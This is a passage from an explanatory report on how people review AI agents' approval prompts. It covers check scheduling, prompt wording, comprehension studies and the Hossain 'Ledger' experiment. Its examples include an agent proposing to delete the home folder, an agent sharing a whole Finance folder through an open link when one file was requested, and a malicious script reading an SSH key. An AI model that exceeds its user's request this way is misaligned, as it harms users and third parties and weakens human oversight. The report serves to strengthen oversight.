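$c_j$ is the time the check takes, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the agent got every step since *i* right. If it did, the user continues from *j*, and $V_j$ is the expected time from there with the best choice of later checks. The sum covers the cases with an error. The first error occurs at step *m* with probability $q_m$. The user then spends $D_m$ finding it and $F_m$ explaining the fix, waits $R_m$ while the agent redoes the work, and continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* with the lowest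 total for each starting point.

The best schedule therefore places more checks where errors are more likely. In one worked example, an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of its first two steps and 85% to 90% on each of the remaining three. Once the user has confirmed the first step, it is best to check again after the second and third steps, then let the last two run without a check between them.

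Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because the user had only the latest steps to consider.

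The experiment's comparison was a single check at the end, but a coding agent that asks before most commands is near the opposite extreme, so the experiment can't show how many prompts such an agent should drop. The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. Some steps can't be redone, and a check immediately after `rm -rf ~` would come after the user's files had been deleted. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent normally is.

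A reasonable compromise would be to group reversible steps into occasional reviews and save prompts for actions users can't undo. This is close to what developers ask for: in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic's auto mode also makes prompts rarer, since it returns users to manual approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users may look more closely at a prompt that appears after an hour without one, though they will also have had less practice at judging prompts.

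### What this means for the sentence

Length matters more when prompts are frequent. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 15-word explanation takes just under four seconds to read. Someone who sees 200 prompts in a day would spend about 12 minutes reading these explanations, or 50 minutes if each had 60 words. Few people will spend 50 minutes a day reading explanations when they nearly always click "yes" afterwards. The longer explanations are more practical for an agent that asks three times a day.

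The decisive words should come first, since a hurried reader may not get any further. Compare two explanations of the same command:

- "This command will make changes to files on your computer, including permanently deleting your home folder."
- "Deletes your home folder permanently, including documents and photos."

The first explanation opens with ten words that would fit almost any command. A user who has seen them on forty harmless prompts has good reason to stop reading there on the forty-first. Even a short template can have this problem if every deletion begins "Permanently deletes files in", because the user has to read past the same words each time to reach the folder name. "Your home folder: permanently deletes everything in it" is less elegant, but users can immediately tell it apart from "Build folder: permanently deletes everything in it".

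Varying the message's appearance might also help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite brain-imaging research by Anderson and colleagues (2015) on how warnings that change their appearance reduce habituation. But random variation would make prompts about the home folder and the build folder look equally novel. A different layout would be more useful if it were reserved for unusual or irreversible effects. The designer could also require users to type the folder's name before the approval button works, which makes them look at the key words. If every prompt required this, it would be unbearable, and people would presumably learn to copy the name without thinking.

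Showing the explanation only on request would keep routine prompts short, but people who click "yes" by habit won't ask for it. Software could instead show the explanation automatically only when there is a consequence worth pointing out, so that seeing one is informative in itself, as with a browser warning.

The detection and false-alarm rates of the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built give a rough idea of how this might work. If those rates held and one request in a hundred were harmful, a user would see about 50 explanations in 1,000 requests, nine of them for harmful actions. The monitor would also miss about one harmful request, and a user who had learned to look for explanations might take the lack of one as a sign that the action was safe.

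## Whether users understand it: wording, detail and technical background

Some prompts don't give users enough information to understand what they're approving. For example, the effect of `python3 setup.py` depends on the contents of the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of uninformative prompts and 80 of automatic approval, where there was no prompt to reword. The two groups overlap slightly and together cover 105 reports. They argue, plausibly, that uninformative prompts are part of the reason people start allowing everything, but a collection of complaints can't test this.

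A confusing prompt can also lead people to approve more than the current action. In the Codex example with the long chained script, the prompt included an option to turn off future requests for `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits the file. Someone who chose that option just to get rid of the prompt would presumably have approved later edits to other files too.

People may not understand a prompt even when it shows the effect instead of the command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that prompts the user about the file an agent is trying to reach, whatever command it uses. In one example, a malicious script triggers the question "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" The question is accurate, and many developers would recognise the file as a private key, which can let whoever holds it log in to the user's other computers. Most other people would see a request to read an obscure file.

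### How Android users understood short labels

The best-known evidence on whether people understand permission requests comes from phones, so it applies to agents only by analogy. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in person. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

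In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 participants who were observed, four (17%) looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

To test comprehension, the researchers asked each survey respondent three questions, drawn at random from a set of 11, about what different permissions allowed an app to do. Respondents could tick any of four options, "none of these" or "I don't know". Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right, and the average score was 21%.

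An answer was scored as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Many people therefore knew roughly what a permission was about but not exactly what it allowed. For example, "Read SMS or MMS" let an app read both sent and received messages, but none of the 54 people who got this question ticked exactly those two options. Some may have expected a single right answer, as scores were generally lower on questions with several. An agent's user can similarly understand that the agent will share something without knowing whether it will share one file or a whole folder.

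Android displayed a large, plain heading above each permission's smaller and more specific label. The headings often misled people. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents thought it let the app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. In the in-person study, one participant saw the permission to read contacts under a heading about personal information and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

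The in-person participants also explained, in their own words, the permissions of an app they already used. On average, they explained 39% of them correctly. Some knew the vocabulary but couldn't connect it to their phones. One said, "I know what they mean in terms of the face value of the words."

Felt and colleagues then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose app lacked this permission, 11 thought it could send messages. The mistake is understandable because a list of what an app can do reveals little about what it can't do unless the reader knows the other permissions, and Android had 134. An agent's explanation can leave the same uncertainty. For example, "Shares the report with Priya" doesn't rule out sharing it with others unless it adds "only".

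Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". The new wording is plainer and names a consequence, but it omits that the app can "send information to the application's server", which their own quiz counted as a correct answer for this permission. A user who cares about privacy would want to know that more than the effect on a phone bill.

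### Finding a fact and drawing a conclusion

More recent evidence on wording comes from an experiment in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026), which tested short explanations of trusted execution environments on 966 people in two surveys. These environments are protected areas of a computer that keep a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine. Few participants had heard of them. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that used the technology, and answered true-or-false questions about who could access their data.

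The first survey compared 12 explanations, which the researchers assembled from interchangeable sentences. Two changes in wording helped, each on a different question:

- Half the explanations said that the technology serves "to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the program and data". The other half said it serves "to allow only authorized people to view or change the program and data". With the plainer version, 95.1% knew that an employee outside the team couldn't access the data, compared with 88.7% with the technical one. The difference was statistically significant in one of the four scenarios.
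- Half the explanations included an extra sentence saying that the data stays protected even if other software on the computer is malicious. With this sentence, 87.8% knew that a malicious program on the same computer couldn't get the data, compared with 74.0% without it. This difference was significant in three scenarios.

In both cases, the wording helped people with a question that it more or less answered. McCall and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2021), who found that extra information in a phone permission dialog made it clearer to users how their choice would affect location tracking.

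Participants did much worse when they had to infer something the text didn't state. In the scenario, a small team would have access to their data, and 87.2% correctly answered that a team member could access it. But only 57.2% recognised that a team member could steal the data and sell it, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Forgetting can't explain the gap, since the explanation was on the same page as the questions and participants could reopen the scenario with a click.

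McCall and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to infer that someone with permission to see data might misuse it. Another possible reason they give is that the harder questions were mostly about the technology's limits, while the easier ones were about its protections. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Some people may also have answered "false" because they thought a researcher wouldn't steal data, even though the question was whether one could.

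The second survey included people who received no explanation. Only 59.0% of them answered the question about malicious software correctly, compared with 77% to 81% of those who read one of the explanations. On the question about stealing data, 63.1% were right without an explanation and between 56.0% and 65.7% with one. People learned what the explanations stated, but reading them didn't help with the question about stealing data, which required a further conclusion.

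More detail didn't solve the problem. Some participants also got answers to frequently asked questions about how the technology works, how people can check it, and where it is already used. They evidently learned from this text. For example, 89.3% of those who had to spend at least a minute on it knew that Android phones verify PINs in such an environment, compared with 26.0% of those who didn't get it. But they did somewhat worse on the question about stealing data (60.1% against 70.4%), and the difference was significant in one scenario. Perhaps a long description of protections makes people less alert to what the protections don't cover.

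Approving an agent's action also requires people to draw conclusions from the prompt. Suppose it says "Makes Sam an administrator of your team's account". Most people could repeat that Sam will become an administrator, but their decision may depend on whether they realise that Sam could then delete everyone's files or remove them from the account. Software can spell this out, because it follows from what administrators of that account can do, but it can't determine whether the user trusts Sam that much.

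A good explanation should spell out the factual consequences of an action and leave the user to compare them with what they want. "Sam will be able to delete your team's files and remove you from the account" tells the user more about those consequences than "Makes Sam an administrator". Designers should also test explanations with questions that the text doesn't directly answer, because people asked only to repeat what a sentence says are likely to do well even if the explanation is poor.

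### What experienced users want to know

Some people who work with software do not fully understand how their agents behave. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or non-existent. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent then did something they had not expected.

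The answers give a fairly clear picture of what these users consider when an agent asks for permission:

- **Scope.** 81.3% were more likely to grant a request when it had clear limits, and 31.8% said they check which file it names.
- **Fit with the task.** 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for.
- **Reversibility.** This came up in the interviews, where one practitioner described relying on backups and Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and how.
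- **What happened afterwards.** 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed.

The survey measured what people say matters to them, not whether including it in a prompt improves their understanding. People may also not read the information they want. Many respondents asked for more records, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

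An approval prompt can cover the first three points, but a record of what happened can only come after the action. That is too late if the agent has deleted something the system can't restore. YoloFS holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them, so the user sees the actual changes rather than a prediction and can still reject them. This doesn't work for an email that the agent has already sent.

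Technical experience may help less than expected. In McCall and colleagues' 88 statistical models of their comprehension questions, people with a computing background did significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. In the Android study, people who had owned their phones longer didn't score higher, and a participant with some experience writing Android apps got the question about text messages wrong.

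Expertise can still help people judge shell commands. For example, someone who knows that `~` means the user's home directory is better able to judge `rm -rf ~`. But that knowledge may not carry over to other systems, and an experienced programmer can be a beginner with a payroll service or an online drive's sharing settings.

### One request in three versions

Suppose a user asks an agent to let her accountant, Priya, read the March budget. The file is in a folder called Finance, and the agent proposes to share the whole folder through an open link. (The request and the tool call are invented.) The prompt could describe this in three ways:

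1. Technical: `share_item(id="f_8841", type="anyone", role="writer", expires=null)`
2. Vague plain language: "Lets others access your budget."
3. Specific plain language: "Anyone with the link can open, change or delete all 214 files in your Finance folder, including payslips. The link works until you turn it off."

| What the user needs to know | Technical | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Anyone, if she knows that `type` refers to the recipient | Somebody else | Anyone who has the link |
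| To what? | Unclear, since `f_8841` could be a file or a folder | The budget, and possibly more | All 214 files in Finance, including payslips |
| What can they do? | Make changes, if she knows what `writer` means | Unclear, since "access" could mean reading or editing | Open, change and delete files |
| For how long? | Indefinitely, if she knows that `null` means no end date | Unclear | Until she turns the link off |

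The vague version is the easiest to read but the least useful, because it would be equally true if the agent shared only the March budget with only Priya. A user who has just asked for that will probably assume that "others" means Priya and approve. Another user might find the word alarming and refuse, even when the action is exactly what she wanted.

The technical version at least contains the word "anyone". A developer who knows this kind of tool could notice it and refuse, but would lose that clue if the prompt showed only the vague sentence, so it is safer to keep the tool call visible below the explanation. A "details" link may not be enough, since Felt and colleagues saw no participant read Android's longer permission descriptions, which appeared only after a click.

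The specific version lets the user compare the action with her request. She wanted one person to read one file, but the agent is about to let anyone with the link change or delete 214 files. She still has to work out some consequences herself, such as that somebody could forward the link to a stranger. If the agent corrects its proposal, the explanation could be "Only Priya can read 'March budget'. She can't change it or open your other files." This explanation is 15 words long, shorter than the warning about the whole folder, and still includes the recipient, the file and the limits.

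Explanations of payments can omit the decisive detail in the same way. "Pays the printing company's invoice" is clear, but it doesn't show whether the agent is about to pay $450 or $45,000. The raw tool call might not make the amount clear to most people either, because some payment systems record amounts in cents and would write $450 as `45000`. "Pays Northgate Printing $450.00 from your business account" gives the user an amount to check against the invoice.

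## Whether better understanding changes the choice: evidence from warnings, privacy notices and loans

Researchers have to measure comprehension and choice separately, because experiments on browser warnings, privacy notices and payday loans suggest that either can change without the other. For example, a user can understand that anyone with a link will be able to delete her files and still click "allow" because she is in a hurry or doubts that anyone would, or she can click "deny" without understanding the prompt, because it was red. None of the experiments involved AI agents, so they apply to approval prompts only by analogy.

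### A safer choice without better understanding

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, describe how they rewrote and redesigned Chrome's connection warning, which may signal an attack or just a badly configured site. (Felt also led the 2012 Android study.)

The old text required roughly an eleventh-grade reading level and referred to a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new text was at about a seventh-grade level. Its heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords, messages and credit cards.

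To test comprehension, the researchers showed people either the new text or the text of one of four existing browser warnings, and collected 7,537 survey answers. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the error while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. This was an improvement, but random guessing would have scored about 50%.

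The new text didn't help people work out which data was at risk. When asked about Bank of America's website, 18% correctly picked bank statements, whichever Chrome text they saw. More than 60% thought a hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

The researchers then ran a month-long field experiment with users of pre-release versions of Chrome. Users heeded 30.9% of warnings with the old text and design, and 32.1% with the new text in the old design. With roughly 4,000 warnings for each version, a difference that small could be chance. Users heeded 58.3% of warnings that had both the new text and the new design.

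The old design gave both choices equal prominence. In the new one, the safe choice is a bright blue button, and the link for continuing is plain grey text that appears only after the user clicks "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", because users should be able to see which choice the browser recommends even if they read nothing. After Google released the new warning to everyone, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%. The share was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

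The text may have had so little effect because people decide quickly. Users responded to half of Chrome's earlier connection warnings within 2.1 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about eight words in that time, which is enough for the new heading but not the explanation below it.

Different people took part in the survey and the field experiment, so the results can't show whether those who understood the warning were more likely to heed it. The researchers also couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, which matters more for approval prompts. The new design clearly made people more cautious, but it may not have made them better at recognising danger. A bright "deny" button beside a half-hidden "allow" link would presumably reduce approvals of both destructive commands such as `rm -rf ~` and routine ones such as `npm test`.

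### Agreeing without understanding

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy, took a six-question quiz on it without being able to look back, and decided whether to consent. The researchers counted five or more correct answers as demonstrated comprehension.

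Everyone received the full policy, but five of the six versions added "pedagogical friction", the researchers' term for small demands on time or attention meant to help people learn. In three versions, parents could consent only after passing the quiz, and those who failed had to review the material and try again. In the other three, parents could consent whatever their score.

| Version of the policy | Passed the quiz first time | Second attempt after failing | Found the time a burden |
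|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | No | 17.4% |
| Key statements highlighted | 19.1% | No | 19.1% |
| Highlights on six pages, at least five seconds on each | 30.6% | No | 24.5% |
| Highlights with plain-language notes | 20.8% | Yes | 40.8% |
| Highlights and notes on six pages, at least five seconds on each | 14.5% | Yes | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then seven illustrated slides, at least five seconds on each | 41.7% | Yes | 31.2% |

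Parents who saw the slides did best on the first attempt, but they saw the main terms twice and spent a median of 70 seconds on the material, compared with 10 seconds for plain text. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no version did reliably better than plain text.

The plain-language notes are the closest this experiment comes to a consequence explanation, and there is no sign they helped on the first attempt. They may have been more useful to people who already knew they had made a mistake. Of the 113 parents who retook the quiz, 75 improved their score, though only 29 passed. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions again after learning which answers were wrong.

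Most parents didn't realise how little they had understood. Across all six versions, 85.4% agreed that they understood the app's privacy terms.

In the three versions without a pass requirement, 97.3% of parents who failed the quiz consented, as did 96.9% of those who passed. Given the group sizes, that is 107 of 110 parents and 31 of 32. Only four of the 142 parents refused, so the experiment had very little chance of detecting a difference in consent between those who understood and those who didn't.

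This is strong evidence that clicking "I agree" doesn't mean someone has understood the terms. It is much weaker evidence that understanding makes no difference to the decision, because parents who understood the policy may have found nothing to object to. To test whether understanding matters, researchers would also need a policy that parents ought to refuse, just as experiments on approval prompts need harmful requests.

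The consent was also hypothetical, since no parent was deciding about their own child's use of a real service. Of the 1,207 people who started the study, 914 didn't finish and were left out of the analysis. Most dropped out near the beginning, but the remaining sample may still include too few people with the least patience for extra steps.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, asked people for information that was actually sensitive. They hired a market research firm to run an online survey about risky sexual behaviour. Respondents thought the survey would help to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*).

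Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, and a control group saw a blank screen. The versions ranged from one that followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to one that followed none. In *The Failure of Transparency*, his 2017 testimony to a congressional committee, Ben-Shahar says the researchers also tested a short warning box similar to a nutrition label. The policy's content should have put people off, since the clearest version, according to Chilton, stated outright that the researchers would sell the data and give it to insurance companies.

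Simplifying the policy had little or no effect on what respondents understood, what they were willing to share or what rights they expected to have. Chilton reported that respondents were "very pleased" with the policy, and that people who saw a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar concluded that people don't read privacy warnings, however simple they are.

Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures don't work, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data. This makes it harder to suspect them of choosing an analysis to fit their expectations. But their experiment can't show what better-informed people would have done, because simplifying the disclosures didn't make people better informed.

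Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler gave 1,441 American social media and email users excerpts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of email. Some people read older, vague policies, while others read current ones that described the practices explicitly. According to the University of Chicago Law School, evidence suggested that participants had read the text closely, but the level of detail made no measurable difference to how they viewed the policies. Many thought they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when they had read only the vague wording.

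Strahilevitz's explanation is that ordinary readers rely on their existing beliefs as well as the text, and tend to assume that a company is allowed to do what it does. If so, the explicit version mostly confirmed what readers already believed.

### Loan costs that changed later borrowing

Information had a clearer effect on people who took out payday loans, small loans that fall due around the borrower's next payday. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, which appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011, ran a field experiment at a national chain of lenders. The participants were customers at 77 stores in 11 states. The control group received their cash in the lender's standard envelope, while the others received envelopes with one of three kinds of added information:

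- **Dollar costs.** Borrowing $300 through payday loans costs $45 in fees for two weeks and $270 for three months. The same debt on a credit card costs $2.50 and $15.
- **Annual rates.** The cost appeared as an annual percentage rate (APR), the standard measure for comparing loans.
- **Repayment pattern.** A simple graphic showed how payday borrowers typically repay.

Four months later, the lender gave the researchers its records of the participants' borrowing. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that all three kinds of information reduced borrowing compared with the control group. Showing the dollar costs reduced it by $55 per pay cycle (23%), showing the annual rates by $38 (16%), and showing the repayment pattern by $28 (12%).

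A customer who knew about the $45 fee could have worked out the $270 herself, since three months is about six two-week periods. But someone who thinks about one loan at a time has no particular reason to do that. Bertrand and Morse attribute the result to information that helps people think less narrowly about the cost over time, especially when they can see the fees add up next to those for other kinds of credit.

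The lender's records show what customers borrowed, but not what they understood. Customers may have learned something new from the information or just been reminded of a cost they already knew. Some may also have borrowed from another lender, in which case the records would overstate the fall in their total borrowing.

The result for annual rates seems to conflict with Ben-Shahar's testimony that APR disclosure has "demonstrably failed to improve borrowing decisions". A possible explanation is that a rate alone means little to most people, whereas Bertrand and Morse's envelopes put the cost of a payday loan in context. J-PAL attributes part of the effect to comparative cost information.

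According to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), the researchers aimed the information on the envelopes at later loans because people who walk into a payday lender have already decided to borrow and are unlikely to reconsider. The envelope also showed the due date, which gave customers a reason to keep it. An approval prompt, by contrast, has to influence a decision the user makes within seconds.

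Later evidence from Texas suggests that similar information can help when people are taking out a loan. In January 2012, the state introduced a disclosure inspired by the experiment. Wang and Burke found that it reduced loan volume by 13% in the first six months. They estimated that city ordinances restricting the supply of payday loans reduced volume by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. Texas didn't randomly assign the disclosure, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the original experiment. Still, the comparison suggests that information changes behavior less than restrictions on the action itself. For an AI agent, such a restriction might be a rule that prevents it from deleting the home folder.

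### Why the results may differ

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate why the loan information worked better. Three conditions seem likely to matter: whether the person has a real alternative, whether the information is new to them, and whether the consequence is concrete and personal.

| Decision | Real alternative | New information | Concrete, personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue past a connection warning | Leave the site, though the user may need it | A possible attack, with no way to know if it is real | Loss of data that may never happen |
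| Accept the children's app policy | Decline, with nothing gained or lost | Some of the terms | None, since the decision is hypothetical |
| Answer intimate survey questions | Keep the information private | Sale of the answers, for anyone who read the notice | Personal, but distant and uncertain |
| Take out another payday loan | Borrow less, or elsewhere | Probably the running total | Dollars the borrower will have to pay |

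A user who refuses an agent's request often has a good alternative. If she refuses `rm -rf ~`, the agent can propose `rm -rf ./~` and still remove the stray folder named `~`. If she refuses to share the Finance folder through an open link, the agent can share only the March budget with her accountant. Either way, she gets what she wanted and loses only a little time.

Sometimes there is no such alternative. Suppose a program requires the user to run its setup script, and she can't read the code or get the program elsewhere. An explanation may worry her, but she will probably still approve if she needs the program. Prompts that offer only "allow" and "deny" can also hide an alternative that exists. Payday loan customers could respond to the cost by borrowing a bit less, and an agent's user may want to approve only part of an action.

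It is harder to say how often the information in an approval prompt would be new to users. Experience probably matters, as it does with loans. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues found that the least experienced quarter of payday borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest predicted this correctly on average. Regular customers in Bertrand and Morse's experiment probably knew roughly what the repayment graphic showed, which may be why it had the smallest effect, though a total of $270 could still have surprised them.

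A developer who has asked an agent to run the tests learns nothing from "Runs your project's tests". But an explanation gives users new information, and might change their decision, when the action differs from what they expect, for example because a shared folder also contains payslips.

A good consequence explanation should therefore leave most answers unchanged. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and users approve 970 of the harmless ones whether or not they see an explanation. They also approve nine of the harmful requests without explanations, but only three with them. The approval rate falls only from 97.9% to 97.3%, but users stop seven harmful actions instead of one. The privacy experiments couldn't have detected such an effect because none of them compared an acceptable policy with an unacceptable one.

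Agent software can often make the consequences concrete and personal. It can name the user's folder, count the files in it, or show the exact amount that will leave their account. Chrome's designers had less information to use, because the browser couldn't tell whether there was an attacker. Felt and colleagues suggest trying warnings that are much more specific to the situation, such as one that displays the user's own Facebook credentials when the problem is with Facebook's website. When a script is unfamiliar, agent software has the same limitation as Chrome, and may only be able to warn truthfully that the script could damage the user's files.

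An agent's action may also harm someone other than the user. Payday borrowers pay their own fees, but if an agent exposes a folder of payslips, the employees lose their privacy. The user may not think of the employees unless the explanation mentions them.

Some people also prefer not to know the consequences of their choices. Svirsky found in *Privacy and Information Avoidance* that many people choose privacy when they have the option, but that some of the same people avoid learning whether they are about to lose it. An agent's user who wants to finish a task has a similar reason not to click "details", because she might find something that forces her to stop. An explanation that is already visible is harder to avoid, though habituation can still lead her to ignore it.

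Users have usually committed to the task by the time an approval prompt appears, much as payday loan customers at the counter have committed to the loan. But users haven't necessarily committed to the agent's method, which they may not have known about until the prompt appeared. Refusing one command is usually much easier than giving up the loan you came for, so an explanation may be more likely to change users' minds if it is clear that they can refuse the action and still get the task done.

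## What experiments on agent approvals have found

Hossain and colleagues have come closest to directly testing consequence explanations in agent approval prompts. They built an interface around such an explanation and measured both what people understood and what they approved. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were harmless, and six broke a restriction the user in the scenario had set. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, 240 with each interface.

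- The conventional prompt showed a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt also showed the exact arguments of the tool call.
- The log also showed the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
- The Ledger showed the same facts as the log but arranged them around the pending action. It put the user's restriction first, highlighted the earlier steps that mattered, and stated their combined effect directly above the buttons.

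The statement didn't identify the action as a violation, so volunteers in the invoice case had to work out for themselves that sending the file broke the instruction to send only totals.

| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved, of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Harmless requests approved, of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
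| Comprehension questions right | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt, but the log, which has no consequence statement, accounts for 22.5 of those points.

This is partly because the conventional and detailed prompts didn't display the user's restriction, so a volunteer deciding whether to send report.csv to the auditor had nothing on the screen to compare the request with. The log added both the restriction and the history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most of the benefit may have come from quoting the user's instruction, which would be far easier to build than a record of where every file came from.

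Volunteers who saw the conventional prompt refused 45% of the harmful requests and only 8% of the harmless ones, so they must have been able to recognize some violations even from the short descriptions.

### The same facts, arranged differently

The log and the Ledger contain identical facts, so comparing them comes closest to showing what the consequence statement adds. Volunteers approved ten fewer harmful requests with the Ledger than with the log, or half a request per person. With only 20 people in each group, two volunteers who approved everything could account for most of the difference.

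After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences among people and scenarios, the difference was -7.9 points (95% interval -19.7 to 3.8). The Ledger might therefore prevent about 20 unsafe approvals per 100 harmful requests, or it might cause about four more. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the Ledger helps at all, which is promising but far from settled.

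The estimate for harmless requests is just as imprecise. After adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for these requests was 1.7 points lower with the Ledger than with the log (interval -10.9 to 7.5).

A larger experiment could narrow these ranges. Judging by the width of the interval, researchers would need roughly 90 people per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about eight points. They should also register their analysis in advance and assign people at random. Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory and don't state how they assigned volunteers to interfaces.

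Comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the Ledger than with the log, again with an interval that includes zero (-4.1 to 14.8). Volunteers' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the Ledger. The clearest difference was in time, with the Ledger saving about 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0). Grouping the relevant steps for the reader evidently saves some work, though volunteers rated the workload of the two interfaces nearly the same.

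Both interfaces still took about twice as long as the conventional prompt. At these speeds, someone who answers 200 prompts a day would spend about 54 minutes on conventional prompts and an hour and 50 minutes on the Ledger. Few people would accept that much extra time for every command, so an interface like this makes most sense for a small number of actions with serious effects.

This experiment also measured both understanding and choice, which most of the research on warnings and privacy notices didn't. Comprehension was 24.6 points higher with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt. The share of correct decisions rose about half as much, by 12.5 points, from 68.3% to 80.8%.

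The results for particular kinds of violation rest on small, overlapping groups of requests:

| Harmful requests approved | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Violation visible in the request itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Violation that depends on earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflow of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that hinges on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

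Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed when data has passed through several intermediate files, and suggest using a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead. They may be right, but the Ledger's rate in these cases (23%) is about the same as its overall rate, and the log did unusually well, so the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

Even the comparison between the log and the Ledger doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence, because the Ledger also changed the layout, highlighted the relevant events and let volunteers open the evidence. A version with all of these changes but no sentence might have done just as well.

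### Better judgement or just more caution

People approved fewer requests of both kinds as the interfaces became more informative. That could reflect better judgement (sensitivity), more caution (bias) or both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating the two when evaluating human oversight of AI, because accuracy alone can hide a change in how much evidence people require before accepting something.

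Let $H$ be the share of harmless requests that people approve and $F$ the share of harmful ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same arrangement for advice from an AI system, with accepted correct advice as $H$ and accepted incorrect advice as $F$. The standard measures of sensitivity ($d'$) and bias ($c$) are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about -1. For the Ledger, $z(0.858)$ is 1.07 and $z(0.242)$ is -0.70, so $d'$, the difference between them, is 1.77. A $d'$ of zero would mean people couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A negative $c$ means they lean towards approval.

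| Interface | Sensitivity $d'$ | Bias $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 1.26 | -0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 1.45 | -0.56 |
| Log | 1.60 | -0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | -0.19 |

Volunteers with the Ledger were both more cautious and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than volunteers with the conventional prompt. If the conventional-prompt group had been equally cautious but no better at telling requests apart, they would have approved about 33% of the harmful requests and 79% of the harmless ones. Volunteers with the Ledger approved 24% and 86%. Caution alone could therefore explain most of the fall in unsafe approvals, but it would have reduced legitimate approvals by twice as much as the Ledger did.

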